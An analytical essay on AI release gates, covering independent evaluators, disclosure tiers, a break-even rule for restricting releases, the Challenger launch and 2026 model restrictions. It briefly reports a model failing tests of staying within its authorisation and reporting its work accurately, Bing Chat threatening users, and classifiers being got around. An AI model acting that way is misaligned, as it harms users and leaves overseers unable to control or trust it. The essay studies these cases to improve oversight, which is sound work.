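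A release gate should be stricter than this panel. The comparison with the threshold did not account for the 8% disagreement, so scoring errors could reverse the conclusion if the model was close to the threshold. The missing agent tests might be acceptable for a simple chat service, but not for API access, where customers can add tools themselves, and even less so for downloadable weights.

### Objections to the three tiers

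Some tests may be too dangerous to share widely, but Vishwarupe and colleagues say that T2 doesn't require publication. They point to medical ethics boards and classified peer review, where small trusted groups examine sensitive material. Computer science has also used confidential review. For a 2020 operating systems conference, a USENIX committee checked authors' artifacts in confidence, including ones that the authors did not make public.

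This answers most of the objection. The paper's example of T3 is a working test of whether a model helps people build weapons, and for some releases that evidence matters most. But several governments have AI safety institutes whose staff already handle such material, so a developer should rarely be able to say that no outsider could review it.

Companies might also avoid the conference and publish safety claims on their own websites. The researchers answer that laboratories want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but it matters less for releases, which developers mostly defend in system cards that no conference reviews. A release gate would have to be enforced some other way, such as by a law or a customer that insists on T2 evidence.

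A third difficulty is that an exactly reproducible test may still predict real use badly, because users behave differently from testers. The scope statement is supposed to make this limitation clear, which would stop authors from presenting a laboratory result as a finding about the product. Predicting real use more accurately still requires better tests.

### What outsiders could check about Claude Mythos Preview

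Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as their main example. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model's hacking ability, and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre published a report on what the model meant for cybersecurity.

Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report, and its capability tests relied substantially on internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Because Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, most laboratories could not have rerun even a fully published test. The researchers chose this case because it was the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

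Both outside reports concern cybersecurity, so they add little to claims about other dangers, such as whether the model pursues goals of its own. An institute with access to a model can write its own hacking tests without seeing the developer's prompts. In ACM's terms, the institute would be replicating the finding, and the developer could keep its own test secret.

Tests can be reproducible even for models that use the web, where pages change daily. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that in one evaluation Anthropic replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-verified documents. The obstacle is that each developer decides for itself when to do this.

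### Reporting standards and legal duties

A common reporting standard would at least let outsiders see what a report leaves out. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, in 2025. Developers who follow it report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. A reader can then check whether a low score came from a serious attempt to draw out the model's ability. Following STREAM doesn't prove that a report is true, and a developer could follow it without giving anyone the means to rerun the test.

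Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories' tests must measure what they are supposed to measure, give results that hold outside the test environment, and be reproducible. The people who run the tests must have suitable expertise, time and access to the model.

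Signatories to the Code must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. A signatory that finds none must count the missing independent test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a mild form of restriction by default, because the developer may have to hold back a model that it could have released with an independent test.

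### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have often had little time and limited access. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that September, using five tasks and API access over 10 business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it, and METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

Another weakness is that outsiders usually see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but a test of a finished model can't prevent harm that happens during training.

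On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started getting access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

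Publication rules matter as much as access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A group between these two will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

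Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

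Good access doesn't make a test repeatable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If METR's staff reach a conclusion by reading internal messages and talking to engineers, another team with the same access might reach a different one.

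### Is confidential review good enough?

Confidential review can be a good substitute for publication when the question is narrow, such as whether a model scored below 60% on a fixed set of questions. A trusted laboratory can rerun the test and report the score. Confidential review is a weaker substitute when the conclusion depends on weighing many kinds of evidence, because readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement as well as their honesty.

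Redactions can stop readers from checking a safety assessment, as happened when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without seeing it readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. METR did list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is good practice. This assessment was separate from the embedded team's work, and Anthropic had a broader right to redact anything that was not public.

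Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement in ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk. Under the three disclosure tiers, commercial value alone would not justify keeping evidence out of T1. The danger of speeding up rivals might, but a company also has its own interest in staying ahead of them, so a reviewer should make the company defend each redaction separately.

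In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says outside scientists may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also lets people find out which evaluators are competent, and lets companies learn from each other's safety work. She concedes that METR did not share its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

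A larger audience is also more likely to find mistakes. Suppose each competent reader has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety test. If readers judged independently, a panel of six would miss the flaw 12% of the time, while 20 outside readers would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller because readers will miss some of the same flaws, but a wider audience also includes people from other fields who would never sit on the panel.

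Still, reviewers given confidential access have disagreed with the company that granted it. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report after seeing five passages omitted from the public version and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. After the review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Someone who read only the public report would have had less evidence for the same criticism.

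Sharing secrets with reviewers carries some risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. In February, METR (2026) had described its existing precautions, which include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and having staff who work on an unreleased model refer to it by a codename.

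Developers can reduce how much they have to share. A company that can't publish 2,000 dangerous prompts could publish 200 milder ones of the same kind, report the model's results on both sets, and let outsiders rerun the public set. It could also publish a hash of the secret prompts before the test, so that a reviewer who sees them later can confirm they are unchanged. For the most dangerous tests, it could give a government institute access to the model and let the institute write its own tests.

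## Why restrict a release when the evidence is inadequate?

It can take months to test a model properly and have outsiders check the results. In the meantime, the developer risks either releasing a dangerous model to everyone or keeping a safe one from people who would have benefited from it. A developer that restricts by default will make the second mistake much more often than the first, so the policy makes sense only if the first mistake is much worse.

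### The break-even probability

A developer should restrict a release if

probability of danger × harm avoided by restricting > cost of restricting

If a model is dangerous, restricting its release avoids the harm it would do after a wide release, minus the harm it would still do after a restricted one. The main drawback is that people lose the value of the uses that the restriction prevents, whether or not the model is dangerous.

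Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. If the model is dangerous, publishing them would cause 1,200 units of harm, while offering the model only to vetted users would cause 200, so restricting the release would avoid 1,000. If restricting it causes a loss of 5 units, the break-even probability of danger is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. At a 2% chance of danger, restricting the release avoids 20 units of harm on average, so the developer should restrict it. At 0.2%, restricting avoids only 2 units, so the developer should publish the weights.

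The rule requires enough evidence to bring the probability of danger below the break-even point, not proof of absolute safety. For example, suppose the reviewers start at 2%, and the model then passes a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The probability falls to 0.2%, and the developer can publish the weights, even though one such model in 500 is dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the probability only to 1.3%, and the restriction should stay.

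If 2% of restricted models are dangerous, 49 of every 50 are safe, so most restrictions will look unnecessary in hindsight. Restricting all 50 causes a loss of 250 units but avoids 1,000 units of harm from the dangerous one.

The same rule favours release when the stakes are lower. If a faulty spelling checker could do only 10 units of avoidable harm, and restricting it also causes a loss of 5 units, the break-even probability of a fault is 50%. Its developer should release it unless it is more likely than not to be faulty.

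### Releases that cannot be undone

Toh and Jain point out that a developer can limit, correct or withdraw a hosted model, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. Other people can retrain the copy, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, then upload the result for others to modify further. Nobody has to test these versions, and the developer may not know that they exist.

Whether a developer can withdraw a release affects how much harm a restriction avoids. Suppose the 1,000 units of harm would build up evenly over ten months, and the developer would notice the problem after one. If it had published the weights, it could not prevent the remaining 900 units. If it had opened a hosted service instead, it could close the service after 100 units. The break-even probability for the hosted service is therefore 5%, ten times as high as for the weights. At a 2% chance of danger, the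 developer should keep the weights private, but a hosted release is better than a permanent restriction.

Closing a service after release works only if the harm builds up gradually and the developer notices it. If a hosted model helps one group make a pathogen, closing the service the next day will not help.

Restricting a release can also cause irreversible losses. For example, a patient may die because a hospital is still waiting for a diagnostic model. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to treat published weights more strictly than hosted services, but it does not show that restriction is always safer.

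### Waiting for better evidence

A temporary restriction lets the developer decide later, when it knows more. Suppose the test that catches 90% of dangerous models takes a month, and a month's delay causes a loss of 0.5 units. The developer keeps the restriction if the test flags the model and publishes the weights otherwise. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, counting both harm and missed benefits.

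| Choice | Expected cost at a 2% chance of danger | Expected cost at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 | 3 |
| Restrict permanently | 5 | 5 |
| Restrict for a month, test, then decide | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Waiting is the best choice in both columns. At 0.3%, publishing is better than restricting permanently, but a developer that could run the test in a month should still do so before publishing.

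For a hosted service, the developer may not have to wait for the test result. At a 0.3% chance of danger, a month of hosted use would cause 0.3 units of expected harm, less than the 0.5 units lost by delaying a month. The developer should open the service and run the test at the same time.

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone is gathering evidence. If nobody is running a test, each month of delay loses another 0.5 units and the developer learns nothing. A restriction therefore needs an exit condition (the evidence or safeguard that would end it) and someone responsible for meeting that condition.

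### Would developers stop testing?

If developers could release untested models widely, they would have a reason not to test. Suppose a developer would earn 100 from a wide release and 20 from a restricted one. A serious test costs 1 and has a 10% chance of finding a danger that would force a restriction.

If the developer runs the test, it earns 91 on average (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 1). If untested models can be released to everyone, the developer earns 100 by skipping the test, so it does better not to test. If untested models get only a restricted release, it earns 20 by skipping the test, so it has a strong reason to test.

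Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a similar incentive to avoid recording dangers. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting safety concerns in writing, because an engineer's email to a supervisor may later help someone sue the company. The paper also cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, although other developers could have learned from one.

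These examples show that companies have reasons to hide what they know, but not that any AI developer has skipped a test to get a model released. The calculation also leaves out some of the reasons developers have to test, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputations.

Restricting release by default gives developers a reason to run tests that the model is sure to pass. Reviewers therefore have to treat a test that could not have found the danger as missing evidence.

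### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of the right booster rocket and let hot gas escape. Engineers had warned about these seals the night before the launch.

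Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of the seals on that flight. The engineers feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time, and they recommended not launching below 53°F.

The evidence was inadequate by the standards of a release gate. Some was missing, because nobody had flown the seals at such a low temperature. The existing evidence also seemed contradictory, because soot had got past seals on a flight at 75°F too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, answered that the colder flight had leaked much more. When NASA's staff asked him to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data.

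NASA officials objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. A senior manager told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, and NASA launched the next morning.

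In normal flight reviews, the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the commission that a colleague had described the meeting as one where engineers instead had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that he had not noticed the change at the time and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals did not fail, so an engineer who claimed that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers could have shown at most that the cold made failure more likely.

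Under the break-even rule, the engineers would have had to prove less. Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew counts as 1,000 units of harm and a short delay counts as 1. NASA should then have delayed the launch if the cold added more than a 0.1% chance of disaster. Boisjoly could not have calculated the exact chance, but nobody at the meeting could have shown that it was below 0.1%.

A permanent limit of 53°F would have caused a greater loss than a single delay. The commission's investigators mentioned a remark by Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that the agency would not be able to launch until April. Even if waiting until April had meant a loss of 20 units, the break-even probability would have been only 2%.

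NASA made other mistakes besides reversing the burden of proof. In July 1985, it made the seals a formal constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the engineers' recommendation. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. A release gate at a software company can fail in the same way if the manager who wants the release can also waive the gate's conditions.

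Casper and colleagues note that Challenger's nine successful launches had made engineers less attentive to warnings. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

### How much evidence should AI policy wait for?

Researchers have disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI before they have good evidence of harm. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on a "high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and for a plan that sets out in advance how governments would respond to particular findings.

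Casper and colleagues replied that demanding a lot of evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and no one can measure a disaster that hasn't happened. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also criticise the earlier paper because five of its seventeen authors had ties to industry that it did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the paper's argument is wrong.

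The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on a release, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to test models and report the results. They concede that a limited understanding of the risks can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, but they consider it a reason to adopt the second kind immediately. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, testing before release and reports of misuse afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, accepts predictions, models and adversarial tests as evidence, along with observed harm.

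Neither side's argument fully supports a legal restriction on a doubtful model, because such a restriction is the first kind of rule. Both arguments support requiring the tests that would settle the doubt. But the principle that decisions that commit people to a course of action need strong evidence should apply to developers as well as governments, because a developer can't take back published weights the way legislators can repeal a bad law.

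### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Nobody can prove that a complex system is perfectly safe, so a gate that required such proof would block every release. The break-even rule avoids this problem but requires a probability, which may be little better than a guess. Casper and colleagues quote *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which says there is no past data for calibrating predictions about the risk from very advanced AI.

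A rough range of probabilities is often enough to decide whether to restrict a release. If reviewers' estimates run from 1% to 10% and the break-even probability is 0.5%, they can agree on a restriction without agreeing on a figure. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 2%, the developer should look for a test that would narrow them. A developer that releases a model without estimating the probability is still acting as if it were below the break-even point.

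The harm figure is easier to abuse. If someone claims that restricting a model would avoid a million units of harm, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 200,000. No practical test could show that the probability of harm is that low, so the rule would in effect require absolute safety. Reviewers should therefore ask how the model would cause the harm and how much of it the restriction would prevent.

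### Defenders, patients and other users

A model that can find security flaws helps the people who fix software as well as those who attack it. If a restriction keeps the model from defenders, they may leave flaws open that attackers find by other means. Restricting a medical model can also cause harm, which is easy to overlook because a patient who missed a better diagnosis will probably never know.

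The developer should count these losses when deciding whether to restrict a release. In the first example, suppose restricting the model would deprive defenders of 30 units of benefit. The total loss from restricting would rise from 5 to 35 units and the break-even probability to 3.5%, so at a 2% chance of danger the developer should publish the weights. But if the developer can preserve 25 of those 30 units by giving vetted defenders access, the total loss falls to 10 units and the break-even probability to 1%. The developer should then restrict the model and give those defenders access.

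Vetted access can't replace everything people get from open weights. Toh and Jain mention private use on one's own computers, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies. They would accept these losses only for the most capable models.

### What if rivals release anyway?

A restriction prevents less harm if another company soon releases a similar model. Suppose a rival will publish equally dangerous weights in two months. The restriction then prevents only two months of harm, or 200 units, and the break-even probability rises to 2.5%. At a 2% chance of danger, the developer should release the model.

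This applies only if the rival's model offers the same dangerous help, and OpenAI's policy requires the company to confirm something like this before relaxing its safeguards. Two companies can also each publish because they expect the other to, making both models public although neither had to go first.

Critics of an AI slowdown also argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. This argument applies more to limits on research than to limits on release, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to develop the next one. But the company loses more revenue and user feedback the longer the restriction lasts.

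### Who benefits from the rules?

Large companies can gain from strict rules. A $5 million safety review would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but would use up half of a start-up's $10 million budget. According to the polemical website Freedom Bunker (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new laws in November 2026. Le Pogam argued that such rules let established companies write the terms and keep others out.

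A company can also exaggerate its own restraint. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic separately delayed training its next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The article accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

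A company's motives don't determine whether its evidence is good, and companies can also gain by demanding more evidence before any restriction, as the tobacco industry did when it called for more research. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage that restrictions give large companies by applying the rules only to very capable models and paying for some of the tests. If a company published its conditions for lifting a restriction, outsiders could see whether it had lifted the restriction for the reasons it gave.

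### Who should decide?

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, because they profit from releases. Governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their own products, and Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the limits for AI. They also recommend safety margins that allow for uncertainty. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that the companies should manage the risks themselves, according to CBS News.

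Giving the decision to officials creates other problems. Freedom Bunker reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei did not say in his essay who would control the regulators. An official might favour certain companies, or block a useful model because people blame officials more for disasters than for delays.

Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures, and his proposals place the burden of proof in two ways. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials could block a release if tests and audits showed that it posed an unacceptable risk to society, or if a model above a certain level of ability did not meet the safety standards for that level. If the evidence were inadequate, the first power would probably let the release go ahead, while the second could stop it.

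The safeguards against abuse are much the same whoever makes the decision. The criteria should be public, and the decision should come with reasons and an expiry date. Both the developer and any laboratory refused access should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

### When is releasing the better default?

Releasing is the better default when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with most changes to ordinary software. It is also better when the model adds little to what people can already get, because a restriction then prevents little harm. Toh and Jain argue for strict limits on the most capable models, but they would let anyone download small models made for teaching. They consider it a mistake to restrict harmless systems out of worry about powerful ones.

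Some evidence, such as how thousands of customers phrase their questions, comes only from use. A company that waited for that evidence before releasing a low-risk chatbot would never release it, so the company should start with a canary release.

The default should also change when the version already in use is known to be dangerous. Suppose the company with the coding agent discovers that its public version reveals customers' passwords. It has a corrected version, but the experts need two more weeks to test whether it refuses to write malicious software. If switching the agent off would seriously harm customers, the company has to weigh a known leak against an uncertain risk. It should release the corrected version immediately and let the experts finish their tests afterwards, unless the correction has made the agent much more likely to give dangerous help.

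## How is a restricted release run, and how does it end?

A developer that restricts a release has to choose who gets access, which functions they can use and what terms they must accept. It also has to plan how the restriction will end, because trusted customers' use of the system won't by itself show whether a safety claim is true.

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to let the agent log in to customers' live servers and install the code it has written. None of the earlier tests involved live servers, so the evidence for this function is missing. The company could write a plan like this:

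| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Users | 12 existing customers that keep up-to-date copies of their servers |
| Functions | The agent can install code, but can't delete databases or change who has access |
| Terms | Customers report every fault within a day and let the company read the agent's logs |
| Evidence to collect | 3,000 installations without lasting damage, and two weeks of attacks by outside experts |
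| Who decides | The head of security, who has no sales target |
| Review date | 1 March, whether or not the evidence is complete |

By the rule of three, 3,000 installations without lasting damage would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If each customer's agent installs code ten times a day, 12 customers will reach 3,000 installations in 25 days, but two customers would take 150 days. Because having too few users can prolong the restriction, the company should decide how much evidence it wants and use that to work out how many users it needs.

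### Who gets access?

Good first users have a lot to gain from the system, can limit the damage if it fails and will report faults. For a model that finds security flaws, they might be the maintainers of widely used software. Developers may also exclude users because of who controls them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has turned away firms under Chinese control.

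Vetting an organisation doesn't protect the passwords of everyone who works there. Suppose 30 organisations each give 20 people access, and each person has a 0.1% chance per month of losing their login to an outsider. The chance that at least one of the 600 people loses a login in the first month is 45%. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the day the company announced it, although Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous for the public. A developer can make a stolen login less useful by tying it to one device and limiting how much each account can do.

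### Which functions should the developer remove?

A developer can restrict a release by removing a tool, limiting how long the system runs or blocking certain requests with classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different levels of protection. Fable is open to anyone, while Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programmes. Mythos's safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

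Tests of the underlying model's abilities apply to both products. But Anthropic needs separate evidence for each set of safeguards, because testing Fable's doesn't show what a Mythos user could get the model to do.

Classifiers also block harmless work. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. The classifier will block 99 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of blocked requests are harmless. The problem is worse for security firms because their ordinary work looks like an attack, which is a good reason to offer them a separate version.

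### What should users agree to?

An access agreement should name the people who may use the system, forbid them to share their logins and specify what the developer may record. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with mandatory data retention, new classifiers and extra filters on prompts, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The classifiers covered hacking, biological research and attempts to train other models on Fable's answers.

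A developer can search stored conversations for misuse that its classifiers missed. But a hospital or law firm may be unable to accept storage, and the developer will then learn less about how such customers use the system. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 was a response to customers' complaints about data retention, safeguards and price.

The agreement should also let users report failures publicly after giving the developer time to fix them. If users need permission to publish, outsiders will hear mostly about the successes and could think the restricted period went well even if it didn't.

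### What should the restricted period find out?

A release to vetted users can show whether a system works, how often it damages files and how often its safeguards interfere with legitimate use. It provides little evidence about misuse, because the developer chose users who were unlikely to misuse the system. If one person in 10,000 would try to misuse it, even a random group of 600 people would have only a 6% chance of including such a person. A month without misuse is therefore likely whether or not the safeguards work.

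The developer has to hire people to attack the safeguards during the same period, and they should test the version that the public will get. A month of trouble-free Mythos use, for instance, would not show that Fable's classifiers were ready for millions of strangers.

### Who may lift the restriction or make an exception?

The person who lifts a restriction should not be the one who most wants the launch. In the plan above, the head of security decides, and the product manager can only submit evidence. A company might also require a second signature from outside the product team, as SAGE does for its release records.

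Some users will have a good case for early access. For example, a hospital under attack may need a hacking model immediately to find the security hole in its network. Each exception should name the user, the function and the reason, and it should expire after a few days unless someone renews it.

The developer should also count its exceptions. If the company with the coding agent admits five extra customers a week, it will have 272 after a year instead of 12, and will in effect have released the function without meeting the exit condition. NASA should have had the same concern when it issued six waivers in a row before Challenger's last flight. Frequent exceptions mean either that the condition is too strict or that managers have stopped taking it seriously, and the developer needs to find out which.

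### Restrictions in 2026

AI companies and the US government restricted several models in 2026 for quite different reasons.

| Model | Trigger | Restriction | Exit condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Adverse evidence: Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public | Internal use, then selected organisations | Stronger safeguards, to judge by what followed | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June |
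| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Adverse evidence about safeguards, of disputed importance | A US order suspended both in June | Disputed | The suspension had ended by September at the latest |
| GPT-5.6 | A government request | Vetted partners only | Presumably the government's agreement | OpenAI released it on 9 July |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic had no plan to release it | Internal use | None | Still internal in August |
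| GPT-6.1 Astra | Adverse evidence: it failed safety tests | No public release | Presumably a version that passes | OpenAI dropped the October launch |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Adverse evidence: its misuse classifiers fell short | No general release | Better classifiers | No reported end by early December |

Unlike the Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra cases, none of these was triggered mainly by inadequate evidence. They are still useful for studying how restrictions end, because a developer has to write an exit condition whatever the trigger.

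### Mythos Preview and the June suspension

Anthropic already considered Mythos Preview's abilities dangerous, so a public release required building safeguards rather than running more tests of those abilities. In June the company released Fable 5, with the new classifiers, to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users.

Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, he thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced the model only in April, so outsiders could observe about half of those four months.

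The US government used its export powers to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* presents the timing as ironic because Anthropic had just called for the whole industry to slow down. Reversing a hosted release disrupts customers who already depend on the model.

Much of the argument was about whether users could get around Fable's classifiers. On the seventh day of the suspension, thezvi argued in *AI #173* that no classifier could separate attack from defence as finely as critics wanted. Both a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it have to find it first. thezvi thought Anthropic could solve this problem only if it stopped trying to block such requests or removed much of Fable's ability to write code.

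If that is right, an exit condition requiring classifiers that nobody could get around would have made the suspension permanent, because no useful coding model could meet it. A more practical condition would be that a skilled team needs at least 100 hours to find a way around the classifiers, and that Anthropic can block any new method within a day. The figures are debatable, but Anthropic could test whether it meets them.

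The trigger is difficult to classify because the classification depends on which safety claim is at issue. A working method of getting around the classifiers disproves the claim that they block every dangerous request. Whether the method gives attackers serious help is a separate question, which depends on what they could already do with other tools. A government order should therefore state which claim the government considers false, so that the developer knows what to fix.

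thezvi put the chance that the suspension would end by 1 July at a little under 50%. It was over by September at the latest, because Anthropic then made Fable 5.1 generally available.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to, and released the model generally on 9 July. Officials might ask for a delay because they have found a danger, want time to look for one, or want to fix government systems before attackers get the model, so a request is not itself evidence of danger. To respond sensibly, the company needs to know which reason applies.

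OpenAI's policy allows the general release of a model rated High if its safeguards are adequate. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, so the government's request could restrict a model that the policy would have allowed OpenAI to release. When a government asks for this kind of delay, it should name the question it wants answered and set a date. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether it has done enough, and the public has no way to know if the question was answered.

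GPT-6.1 Astra had failed tests of whether it stayed within its authorisation and reported its work accurately. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Because this evidence is adverse, OpenAI has to change the model or its safeguards and then show that the change worked. Repeated attempts raise the chance that an unsafe version passes by luck. If each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing a test, and OpenAI tests ten such versions once each, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

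If engineers use a test's results to guide training, the model may also learn to pass that test without behaving better elsewhere. An exit condition after a failed test should therefore require a new test that the training team has not seen. The developer should run this test only once, on the version it intends to release.

### A model with no exit condition

In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was stronger than Mythos 5. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans at the time to release Model 2 to outsiders.

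A company may keep a model internal for ordinary reasons, such as its running costs or a better model on the way. But if Anthropic never planned to release Model 2, it did not need to write down what evidence a release would require, and customers could not know whether it kept the model internal for safety.

Keeping a model internal can also help the company that made it. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it kept working internally while its rivals slowed down. Incidents during testing in 2026 show that restricting a model's release does not remove the risk inside the laboratory.

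### Anthropic's November measures

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes new laws and describes measures that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. News reports mixed some of these up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage about releases but applies the six-week delay to a model's public launch, when it refers to the start of training for a later model.

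**The release pause** applies to Anthropic's new frontier (most advanced) models. Anthropic delayed some launches until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This finding is adverse evidence about a safeguard.

It isn't clear which models the pause covers. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Either the pause began after that launch or it applies only to models more capable than those two. Scripps News also points out that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months.

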